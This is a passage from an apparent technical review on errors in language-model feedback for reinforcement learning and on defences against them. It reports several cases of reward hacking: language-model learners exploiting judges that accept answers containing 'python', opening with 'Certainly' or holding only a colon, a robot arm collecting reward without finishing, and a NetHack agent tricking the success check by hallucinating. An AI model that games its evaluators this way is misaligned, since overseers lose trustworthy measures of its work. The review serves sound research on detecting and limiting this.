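The analysis also assumes that the agent completes an instruction by reaching certain identifiable states. This assumption suits "pick up the key" better than an instruction about how to behave along the way, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem strong to some readers. The evidence for the ranking is therefore mainly experimental.

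### Worse than no extra reward

Huang and colleagues trained agents in three environments where reward is sparse. They wrote 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of ladders, ropes and locked doors. In the MiniGrid task, the agent must touch at least three objects in the right order in a nine-room building. In Crafter, it follows a fixed list of instructions that ends with mining a diamond.

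They tested two similarity rewards. Pixl2R scores only the latest image, while ELLM−, a variant of ELLM, scores a short stretch of play against the prepared instructions. For comparison, they used DEIR, which rewards novelty and does not use the instructions. The scores in the table combine the agent's success rates on all the instructions, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Extra reward | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
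|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM− and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Neither similarity reward did better than no extra reward. In MiniGrid and Crafter, both also undid much of the benefit of seeking novelty. Adding Pixl2R, for example, cut the novelty-seeking agent's MiniGrid score from 55.5 to 17.3.

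In Montezuma's Revenge, false positives clearly misled the agent. It received rewards in many places unrelated to the goal, including when it fell off a cliff, and it learned to repeat simple movements that earned them. The other two environments provide less clear evidence that false positives did the harm. In MiniGrid, the model also missed many real successes, probably because it had learned from photographs and the game consists of abstract shapes. In Crafter, the instructions also hindered the agent because they didn't cover events such as a zombie attack.

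Another experiment in Montezuma's Revenge separated the two errors. Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the agent's position, so they could choose which mistakes the program made. The agent had to leave through a locked door, and in every row of this table it also received a novelty reward. A higher learning score means the agent earned more over the whole of training.

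| Rewards for following instructions | Reached the exit | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small extra rewards near each target | 73% | 0.183 |
| Rewards for steps in any order | 17% | 0.051 |

The small extra rewards made falling off a cliff worthwhile if the agent passed close enough to a target on the way down. When the order of the steps didn't matter, agents walked left to the door to collect the reward for the last instruction, without first getting the key. They could have earned more by completing every step, but the novelty reward usually didn't draw them away from the door.

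Huang and colleagues treat the agent with no instruction rewards as an extreme case of false negatives, since it misses the reward for every correct step. On that view, withholding every instruction reward did less harm than adding a few false ones. But this agent could still learn from a novelty reward. Without the novelty reward, agents reached the exit only if they received correct instruction rewards, and then they always did. False negatives therefore do little harm only if the agent has some other way to find the goal.

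In another test, Huang and colleagues either removed a given percentage of the true rewards or added small false rewards over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards hurt performance more. However, 10 per cent of the map may contain many more locations than 10 per cent of the true rewards, so the two conditions may have involved very different numbers of errors.

### A stricter reward

The original similarity methods give a little reward at every step until the agent has collected 2.0 for an instruction, then move on to the next one. If the agent earns 0.4 per step without carrying out the instruction, they still move on after five steps.

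Huang and colleagues propose BiMI, short for binary mutual information, which gives one reward per instruction and only when the similarity is high:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity}\ge q]-p,\;0\big)$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold $q$ and 0 otherwise. The team set $q$ using examples of correct behaviour, aiming to accept at least 90 per cent of them. The term $p$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. If that share is 30 per cent for "climb the ladder", the reward for climbing the ladder falls from 1 to 0.7. The reduction is largest for instructions that the model classifies as fulfilled on almost every step, because it probably can't recognise them.

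| Extra reward | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM− with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM− with BiMI and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

On average over the three environments, BiMI improved Pixl2R by 67 per cent and ELLM− by 22 per cent. MiniGrid contributed most to these averages, because the original rewards had done very badly there and left plenty of room for improvement. Compared with novelty alone, which is a harder baseline to beat, BiMI and novelty together did clearly better in Montezuma's Revenge, about the same in MiniGrid, and far worse in Crafter.

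In Crafter, the frequency penalty hurt performance. A player has to drink water repeatedly to survive, so reducing the reward for frequent events also discourages necessary ones. The binary reward without the penalty scored 10.7 with Pixl2R, compared with 9.4 for the original method.

A high threshold also helps with newer models. *VLAW* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from 2025, to judge whether a robot has completed its task. Accepting every "yes" produced too many false positives, so the system counts a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This sharply reduced false positives in a sample of 40 recordings that people had labelled.

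Making the reward binary is more questionable. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a vision-language model to judge whole episodes of robot play in three simulated tasks. Robots learned much more slowly from its success-or-failure labels than from its progress scores. The two results don't really conflict, because BiMI divides the task into many instructions, so its agent still gets credit for partial progress from a series of yes-or-no rewards, while a robot with one such reward per episode gets no credit for nearly finishing.

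### Errors that a learner can repeat

Research on language models that learn by reinforcement learning has produced many more tests of the two errors. The learner writes an answer or a program, and a checker rewards it if the result seems correct. Suppose the checker makes random mistakes, rewarding wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejecting correct ones with probability $\rho^-$. The average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is then

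$$J=(1-\rho^-)-\rho^+=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

The two error rates affect $J$ equally. With 30 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives, $J$ is 0.6, and swapping the two rates leaves it unchanged. In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors slow learning but don't reverse it as long as $J$ is above zero. At zero, learning has no consistent direction, and below zero the learner comes to prefer wrong answers. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors found the boundary where the model predicts it.

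*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also swapped the two error rates in programming tasks. With 50 per cent false negatives and 5 per cent false positives, the learner's best score was 0.896, compared with 0.878 with the rates reversed. When the lower rate was 15 per cent, the order flipped, with scores of 0.860 for mostly false negatives and 0.886 for mostly false positives. Nearly all of these figures come from a single run, so small differences mean little. The paper concludes that the results do not establish that either error is generally better to avoid, which contradicts a fixed ranking like that of Huang and colleagues.

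*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and attributes much of the disagreement to whether the learner can learn to trigger the error. Random false positives reward different bad answers each time, so they give the learner no pattern to pick up. But if the checker always accepts answers that contain a certain word, the learner can learn to use that word every time.

In one study, the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks wrongly rewarded any answer containing "python". The learner's accuracy fell to less than 1 per cent, compared with 86 per cent under a correct checker. With a similar flaw that rewarded answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64 per cent. When a flaw worked only half of the time, the learner did not exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the trick brought compared with trying to solve the task, and on how often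 the learner had already produced the trick by chance.

This fits the results in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that earns a reward for jumping off a certain cliff can jump off it again in the next episode. Huang and colleagues' ranking is therefore most plausible for errors that stay in the same place, and much less plausible for random ones. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives were slightly more harmful even when errors were random. In programming tests with $J$ equal to 0.3, learners reached 16.0 per cent with mostly false negatives and 14.6 per cent with mostly false positives.

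Learners can also work around false negatives if they can earn the reward another way. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. But if the checker rejects every correct answer to a class of problems, the learner can't make progress on those problems.

### Do stronger models make fewer false positives?

Gupta and Joshi also collect results showing that some language-model judges approve an answer that consists only of a single symbol, such as a colon, or an empty phrase such as "Thought process:". On average, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 approved such answers about 81 per cent of the time, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 67 per cent, GPT-4o 15 per cent and OpenAI's o1 6 per cent. Gupta and Joshi note that larger judges were not reliably safer.

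These tests used fixed inputs, whereas a learner keeps searching for whatever the judge accepts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured what happens during training, using a small language model as the learner and school mathematics problems as the task. The learner's only reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted when the learner had half a billion parameters.

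| Judge | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers than smaller ones from the same family, but judges of similar size from different families differed a great deal. Llama and OLMo looked almost equally reliable before training, but OLMo ended up accepting considerably more wrong answers. Even the best judge became about three times as likely to accept a wrong answer.

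Accuracy did not clearly improve under any of the judges, and with a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo it fell from 33 per cent to 2 per cent. When Wang used correct rewards instead, the accuracy of a larger learner, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose by about five percentage points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller learner showed no clear gain even with correct rewards.

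Most of the accepted mistakes looked like ordinary solutions. In one, the learner correctly calculated 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. Other exploits are easier to spot. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a learner raised its scores from a small judge by adding unnecessary brackets and HTML tags.

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) compared a judge with a more accurate version developed from it. Learners exploited the more accurate version in all three training runs and the original in only one. According to the paper, training can reinforce a trick only if the learner tries it and the judge rewards it. Before training, there were only 19 examples of such tricks in 174,760 responses. A judge can therefore score very well on ordinary answers and still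 have a flaw that training will find.

Judging robots from video seems to be harder still. Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on about 2,800 recordings of real robots, and none did well across all the tasks. Two models they trained for this purpose, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, outperformed much larger general ones. In their simulated tasks, robots learned better from more accurate reward models, with a correlation of 0.83.

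Most of these judges are models from 2024 and 2025. Models from late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes on the same tests, which should make exploitation slower and less severe. A learner could still exploit them, because it may try millions of behaviours and needs to find only one that the judge consistently gets wrong.

### A robot that never finished the job

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, document a clear case of a policy exploiting its judge. They trained a simulated robot arm using only the verdicts of a vision-language model. In a nut-assembly task, the arm had to pick up the nut and put it in place, but the model often reported success too early, sometimes as soon as the arm had picked up the nut.

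As training went on, the arm collected more and more reward from the model but, according to the simulator, never completed the task. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. The same thing happened to Huang and colleagues' agents when they earned rewards for part of an instruction, although the model judging the arm was far newer.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced these errors by changing the instruction that the model received, without retraining the model. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with between three and ten demonstrations of the task and cuts them into clips that end at different moments. A second vision-language model sees examples of wrong verdicts and rewrites the instruction. The system keeps the new version if it gets a higher value of

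$$\text{share of failures rejected}+0.01\times\text{share of successes accepted}$$

This makes rejecting failures a hundred times as important as accepting successes. A perfect instruction scores 1.01, but one that makes the model answer "no" to everything still scores 1.00, even though it would teach the robot nothing. The search rarely recovered once it reached such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it several times from different starting points and took the best result.

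Robots learned better with the rewritten instructions than with earlier ways of using these models as judges. But the demonstrations come from an expert, so their examples of failure are mostly moments before a success. An instruction that works for those examples may still lead the model to accept a strange position that only a learning robot would get into.

### Two versions of the same prompt

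Rewording an instruction can improve a robot's behaviour, but it can also change an agent's behaviour unintentionally. Klissarov and colleagues tested this by writing a second version of Motif's prompt for comparing NetHack messages, with almost the same meaning. They changed "descriptions" to "messages", replaced the request for an analysis with one for a summary of the messages' meaning and obvious effects, and added an instruction to comment on the model's uncertainty. They kept the hints about good play, such as killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs.

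The two prompts led to similar results when the goal was a high game score, but not when the goal was to find the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With the new prompt, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the oracle, whereas with the original prompt it stayed near the start and found a way to trick the game.

According to Klissarov and colleagues, the wording changes some of the language model's preferences, which changes the reward, and training the agent on a slightly different reward produces very different behaviour. They changed several phrases at once, so we can't tell which one was responsible. For example, the request to comment on uncertainty may have led the model to answer "none" more often, which would bring the rewards of different messages closer together.

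A designer probably could not have predicted the outcome by inspecting the labels, because both prompts can produce preferences that look right. The agents' scores on the main task did not indicate it either. To find out whether the wording matters, a designer may have to train an agent with each version of the prompt, which takes far more resources than relabelling the data.

### Hallucinating the oracle

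The trick took a surprising amount of skill. The agent waited on the first level, often surviving for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then had to find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the oracle. The task then counted as complete, because the game's success check was based only on how the nearby character appeared.

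An agent trained only on the environment reward did not discover this, because it received no reward until it completed the task and was very unlikely to complete such a long sequence by chance. An agent trained only on Motif's reward had no incentive to do it either, because that reward has no special connection with the oracle.

Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight. It may also have encouraged the agent to eat corpses, since messages offering a corpse to eat were among those it rewarded most. These behaviours let the agent find a hallucinated oracle by chance, and the environment reward then reinforced everything that had led to it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where two rewards produce acceptable behaviour separately but unacceptable behaviour when an agent optimises them together.

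They then changed the task so that finding the oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. When trained with both Motif's reward and the game's, the agent still learned to find the real oracle, but less reliably than it had with the trick. With Motif's reward alone, it did only slightly better than the other methods. Motif had therefore given the agent abilities that were also useful for the intended task, and the agent used them for whichever route the game rewarded.

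### Was the reward or the test at fault?

The agent abandoned the trick and looked for the real oracle when either the test was made stricter or the prompt was changed, with the other left as it was. The trick therefore depended on the particular combination of prompt and test, which supports Klissarov and colleagues' choice of name.

Even so, the environment's test seems more clearly at fault. It was supposed to check whether the agent had found the oracle, but it checked whether something nearby looked like the oracle. Motif's reward was meant to encourage good play in general, and it mostly did. It was never presented as a measure of success on this task. An agent that learned to explore better by some other method might have found the same trick.

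The name also slightly understates the fault in the environment reward. The agent trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because it was too weak to succeed by any route. An ideal learner trained only on the environment reward would choose the trick if it is easier than going down more than five levels. Even adding a kind of reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged would not help if the trick is the best policy under the faulty test.

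A flaw in a task's own reward may do no harm for years because no agent is capable enough to exploit it. A language model's guidance can quickly make an agent capable enough, so a designer who adds such guidance to an existing task should check the task's reward again. The success rate will not reveal the problem. Klissarov and colleagues discovered the trick only when they examined the agent's behaviour.

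## How can a learner limit the damage of wrong feedback?

A designer can't expect to find every error in a language model's feedback before training starts, but can set up the training so that the remaining errors do less harm. For rewards, an old method lets the model influence what the agent tries first without changing which policy is best.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. At each step, the agent receives the discounted change in potential on top of the environment reward:

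$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, these extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel because the agent gains each state's potential on arriving and loses the same amount on leaving. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best, even if the potentials are wrong.

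Suppose the discount rate is 0.9, holding the key has a potential of 5, and not holding it has a potential of 0. Picking up the key earns $0.9\times5-0=4.5$. Dropping it on the next step earns $0.9\times0-5=-5$, which counts as $-4.5$ after discounting, so the total is zero. If the agent instead received a plain bonus of 4.5 for every pickup, it could collect the bonus every second step forever. Those bonuses would total about 23.7 after discounting, far more than the 1 it gets for opening the door. This kind of error is older than language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an agent on a simulated bicycle that drove in circles to collect extra rewards.

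Giving a bonus only once prevents the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose an open exit is 20 steps away, and a detour past a useless key makes the route 28 steps long. With a discount rate of 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.82. If the agent gets a single bonus of 0.1 for the key at step 10, the detour is worth 0.85, so the agent will take it. Ng and colleagues proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any extra reward that isn't a difference of potentials may change the best policy.

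### What the guarantee leaves out

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the final potential has to be zero. Suppose an agent picks up the key on its first step and falls into lava on its second, which ends the episode. If the final state keeps its potential of 5, the agent still receives a total of $0.9^2\times5=4.05$ from shaping, even though it died. The same paper notes that the potentials may change during training, so a system can improve them. The terms still cancel as long as each step subtracts the number that the previous step added.

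*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) observes that ELLM, Motif, Eureka and Text2Reward lack this guarantee, and argues that any system using a language model's feedback should use potentials or justify not using them. This is a sensible default when the environment has its own reward. It would be useless in the negotiation experiments of Kwon and colleagues, where the model's judgement was the only reward, because cancelling the model's contribution would make all policies equally good.

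A Motif-style reward model could supply the potentials without any new queries, and it should work well because the rewards it learns already resemble estimates of a state's value. The reward Motif gives the agent is harder to turn into a potential because it depends on how often a message has appeared in the episode, which the current screen doesn't show. The designer would have to add those counts to the state and define the potential on this larger state. The agent would also need to observe the counts, or it would receive different rewards for the same screen with no way to predict the difference.

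The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) studied Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning the estimates $Q(s,a)$. He proved that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the starting estimates and leaving the rewards alone. Given the same experience, the two learners make identical updates and choose actions with identical probabilities. A wrong potential is therefore no worse than wrong starting estimates, but these can make learning very slow. Wiewiora notes that when the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

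A reasonable potential doesn't always speed up learning, either. In tests on a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary extra rewards, but performance depended much less on the size of the rewards the designer chose.

### Starting values that experience can correct

A potential applies to a whole state, so it can't directly favour one action over another. *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics* (Wu, 2024) has GPT-4 write values for particular actions. GPT-4 receives a task description and some human feedback, and writes a short program that returns a few examples, each with a state, an action and a value. The agent's $Q$ network first learns to reproduce these values, then learns from the environment as usual.

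Wu claims that this speeds up learning without affecting the final policy, because later experience overwrites mistaken values. His proof shows only that the estimates converge to the best values for the data the agent has collected. If those data never include the route to the door, the values won't account for it. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas his experiments use neural networks in eight environments with continuous states and actions.

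An agent can learn from experience that an action is overvalued, but it may never correct a value that is too low. Suppose GPT-4 gives standing still a value of 5, while the best alternative has a correct estimate of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.9, each step spent standing still lowers its estimate by 1 per cent, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate wastes about 160 steps before it moves on. Now suppose GPT-4 gives the right action a value of −5 and the others are worth 0. The agent won't try the right action, and so won't discover that the estimate is wrong, unless it also explores at random. Wu recognises that undervaluing the best action is the harmful case.

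The advice also has to stop. Wu's general formula adds the model's value to the target of every update, and doing this forever would be the same as adding a permanent reward. In his speed tests, GPT-4 gave advice only once, before training.

In those tests, GPT-4 supplied between two and four values per task. In all eight environments, the agent learned faster than the same algorithm (TD3) without advice. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, it learned the task in 140,000 steps, while TD3 and three other standard algorithms failed. In the other seven environments, it needed 10 to 43 per cent fewer steps than TD3. A few well-chosen values seem able to help, but people contributed feedback, so we can't tell how much of the knowledge came from GPT-4.

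Wu tested recovery from wrong advice only on Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pole upright. The false values encouraged the agent to let the pole hang still. It recovered whether it received them at the start, halfway through training, after it had learned the task, or every 10,000 steps. An agent given a misleading extra reward did not recover, but that reward was not potential-based, so the comparison leaves out potential-based reward shaping, the older method with the same aim. Recovery is also easy on Pendulum because the environment gives a reward at every step. In a task that gives no reward until the agent opens a door, a wrong value could last much longer.

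### Checking a plan before rewarding it

A program can catch some errors before they reach the learner. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Model-based Search* (Bhambri, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents one such program, MEDIC, for small BabyAI rooms. GPT-3.5 plans a route one action at a time, in a version of the room where every action has a predictable result. MEDIC has the room's layout and rules, so it can check whether each action is possible. If GPT-3.5 tries to walk through a closed door, MEDIC rejects the move and prompts it again with a list of the actions already ruled out. The finished plan then provides extra rewards for an agent learning in the original, less predictable room.

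| Room | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with MEDIC | Average plan length | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 0% | 100% | 15.2 | 11 |
| Empty room | 0% | 100% | 27 | 4 |
| Gap in the lava | 0% | 100% | 16 | 6 |

The plan lengths suggest that MEDIC accounts for much of the jump from 0 to 100 per cent. It rejects impossible moves but not pointless ones. In the empty room, the plans took 27 steps to cover a distance that needs four, with a limit of 30. Choosing at random among the moves MEDIC allows might also reach the goal quite often in such a small room, but Bhambri and colleagues don't report this important control.

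The plans helped most where the order of events mattered. Agents learned much faster in the room with the key, somewhat faster beside the lava, and no faster in the empty room. In a slightly larger room with a key, the plan improved efficiency by about 29 per cent for PPO and 52 per cent for A2C, another standard algorithm. GPT-3.5's unchecked plan contained only one correct action, and the agent gained nothing from it.

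Bhambri and colleagues present the extra rewards as potential-based, but the rewards they describe rise steadily along the plan and attach to particular state-action pairs. Such rewards aren't differences of potentials, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover them. This may be one reason why, when *MIRA* later tested the method in a locked room with distracting objects, the agent learned quickly at first but levelled off below both MIRA and LLM4Teach.

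The larger difficulty is that the critic needs a model of the environment. Given such a model of a small grid, an ordinary search algorithm can find the shortest plan without a language model, as Bhambri and colleagues did for comparison. They suggest their approach for problems where that search would take too much computation. The approach seems most promising where a program can check each step but can't easily find the whole route.

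### Asking again, asking in reverse and declining to answer

Without a model of the environment, a designer can at least ask the language model each question several times and check whether the answers agree. If each answer is independently right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and the majority of five 84 per cent. But errors caused by misinterpreting a question will tend to recur every time it is asked. Suppose the model always gets a fifth of the questions wrong and answers the rest correctly 87.5 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 70 per cent, but the majority of five is right only 79 per cent of the time, and more repetitions cannot raise this above 80 per cent.

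Voting can even make the feedback less accurate. If the model gets a question right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five answers is right only 32 per cent of the time. Gupta and Joshi's review found that learners exploit errors they can trigger reliably, so voting could make an occasional error easier to exploit by making it more regular.

A more specific check is to repeat a comparison with the options in the opposite order, which catches answers that depend on which option came first. This made the labels more accurate in Tu and colleagues' robot experiments. It can't help if the model prefers the wrong option in both orders, for instance because the captions don't mention that a pill is red.

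Allowing the model to answer "none" or "unsure" avoids forced guesses, and a strict threshold like the one in BiMI likewise withholds the reward in doubtful cases. Both work only if the model's doubts coincide with its mistakes. Common training methods can weaken that connection. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, explain that a reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalise guessing, and that training on it often makes a model's confidence less accurate. They also have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and change the reward to

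$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\big(q-\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2$$

A model that is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.49 on average if it reports 70 per cent confidence, but only 0.40 if it reports 100 per cent. More generally, if the chance of being right is $p$, the best confidence to report is $p$, which scores $p^2$ on average. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

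*MIRA* combines several of these checks. When the language model provides the probability of each word, MIRA measures confidence by the geometric mean of those probabilities. Otherwise it queries the model several times and measures how well the answers agree. It discards advice whose confidence is below a fixed threshold, though the paper acknowledges that confident errors can still get through. MIRA also reduces the weight of the advice to zero as training goes on, much as LLM4Teach does with its teacher. In a test with the filter switched off and the language model changed late in training, learning slowed and the final return fell slightly, but the agent's performance did not collapse.

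Lowering the weight of an intrinsic reward also works against repeated errors, because the agent eventually learns from the environment reward alone, but the weight may have to fall a long way before this helps. With a discount rate of 0.99, an agent that picks up the key on every second step, for a bonus of 1 each time, can expect a return of about 50. If the door is ten steps away, opening it is worth about 0.9, so the loop is still the better choice until the weight drops below about 0.02. If the agent has not opened the door by then, it may have nothing left to guide it. Potential-based rewards avoid this problem because the loop earns nothing at any weight.

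### Weighting advice by confidence

A schedule treats all advice given at the same time alike. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, instead set the weight separately at each step, according to how uncertain the adviser is:

$$P(a)=(1-H)\,P_{\text{LLM}}(a)+H\,P_{\text{agent}}(a)$$

The adviser was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they trained further on the correct moves for a grid with a key and a door. They measured its uncertainty much as Monteiro and colleagues measured their agent's, by running it several times per step with random parts switched off. $P_{\text{LLM}}$ is its average prediction over these runs, and $H$ is the entropy of that average, scaled from 0 to 1. The adviser therefore has complete control when it is certain ($H = 0$) and none when it is completely uncertain ($H = 1$).

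The total reward over training was 4,319, compared with 938 without advice. Most of the benefit came from the advice itself, since an adviser run only once per step reached 4,240. The 2 per cent difference comes from a single random seed and could easily be chance. When the weight fell steadily from 1 to 0, the total was only 2,978. But that comparison favours the entropy rule, because the rule lets the adviser keep helping until the last episode, while under the schedule the agent must manage with less and less help.

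*Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula with a better-trained adviser. On a four-by-four grid, the agent succeeded in 99.9 per cent of its training episodes, compared with 94.0 per cent when the adviser ran only once per step. On an eight-by-eight grid, the figures were 99.7 and 72.3 per cent.

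These results provide little evidence about how to defend against wrong advice, because the adviser had learned from optimal plans and chose the optimal action 99 per cent of the time. The agent updated its own policy only every 50 episodes, yet on the smaller grid it failed just once in 1,000. It must therefore have succeeded almost every time before its first update, which means the adviser was solving the task. Bhatta and colleagues also used a single random seed, and running eight passes per action takes eight times as much computation for each piece of advice.

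The formula works badly when the adviser is confident but wrong. Suppose the adviser puts 97 per cent of its probability on a wrong action and divides the rest equally among the other four. $H$ is then about 0.11. Even if the agent has learned to choose the right action every time, the combined policy chooses it only 12 per cent of the time. More experience doesn't help, because the weight depends on the adviser's confidence and not on the results of its advice. In Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's tests, the adviser's uncertainty was below 50 per cent for about a fifth of its wrong advice.

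A model's stated confidence is easier to obtain, but some systems discard much of the information in it. *LLaPipe* (2025), which builds data-preparation pipelines, gives its adviser a total share of the decision that doesn't depend on confidence, then divides that share among the adviser's suggestions in proportion to their stated confidence. Two suggestions with 20 per cent confidence each therefore get the same influence as two with 90 per cent each.

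The adviser's confidence is more useful once a system has corrected it against actual results, as Ding and colleagues did with practice questions. The test that Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan apply before following advice uses the agent's own estimates of each action's value instead of the adviser's confidence.

Jain and Grossmann add hints to the agent's observations and let the agent determine how much weight to give them. This could make even consistent errors useful. If the model always confuses left and right, an agent can learn to do the opposite of what the hint suggests, whereas random mistakes only make the hint less useful. But the agent has to earn some reward before it can learn how to use the hints.

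### What each defence guarantees and costs

Defences against wrong feedback differ most clearly in how they handle repeated errors. If a model consistently gets a fact wrong, querying it again won't help, so the correction has to come from the environment or from a program that encodes the rules.

| Defence | Guarantee | If the model repeats one error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based rewards | The best policy stays the same | Learning may be slower | Needs a sound environment reward |
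| Model-written starting values | Convergence to the best values for the collected data, in finite problems | Corrected if too high, perhaps never if too low | Extra exploration |
| Checking plans with a critic | Every step is possible | Stops impossible steps but not pointless ones | A model of the environment and repeated queries |
| Comparing in both orders | Discards answers that change with the order | No protection | Twice the queries |
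| Majority of several answers | Fewer errors if they are independent and the model is usually right | No protection | Several times the queries |
| Letting the model abstain | None | Helps only if the model has doubts | Fewer labels per query |
| Weighting by confidence | None | A confident error keeps control | Several passes per action, or past results for calibration |
| Lowering the weight to zero | The final objective is the environment reward | The influence fades | A schedule that suits the task |
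| Giving advice as an observation | None | The agent can learn to ignore or reverse it | The agent may go on needing the model |

A designer can combine several of these methods with little extra computation. Comparing a few thousand pairs in both orders removes some of the noise before the reward model learns from them. Using that model's output as a potential then prevents the remaining errors from changing the best policy.

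## What changes when the learner is itself a language model?

A learner that is itself a language model acts by writing text, so it can use another model's advice with much less translation than a small network needs. It writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A larger model with the same vocabulary can teach it by calculating the probability it would have given each token the student wrote. The student can also phrase its own questions, so it can choose what to ask as well as when.

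### A score for every token

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher and learner sharing a vocabulary. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of on-policy distillation with language models to MiniLLM, a 2023 method.

First the student writes an answer, or plays an episode in which each move is a short piece of text. The teacher then reads this text without writing anything. For each token $x$, it computes the probability it would have given $x$ after the same preceding text $c$. The training signal is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's:

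$$A(x)=\ln \pi_T(x\mid c)-\ln \pi_S(x\mid c)$$

An update makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely, in proportion to the size of the signal. The student then generates new text, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the student is playing a household game and has to fetch a mug, but writes "take plate". The student gives "take" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, so the signal is $\ln(0.6/0.2)=+1.10$. The student gives "plate" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, so the signal is $\ln(0.05/0.5)=-2.30$. These signals separate the good word from the bad one, whereas a reward at the end of the episode would apply equally to both words.

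This means querying the teacher at every step, which was far too slow for a small agent in a fast simulator. It is practical here because the student is also slow and the teacher can score a whole answer in one pass. But the designer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models' vocabularies have to match. If one model splits "cupboard" into two tokens and the other doesn't, their probabilities can't be compared token by token.

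### Advice for places the teacher would not go

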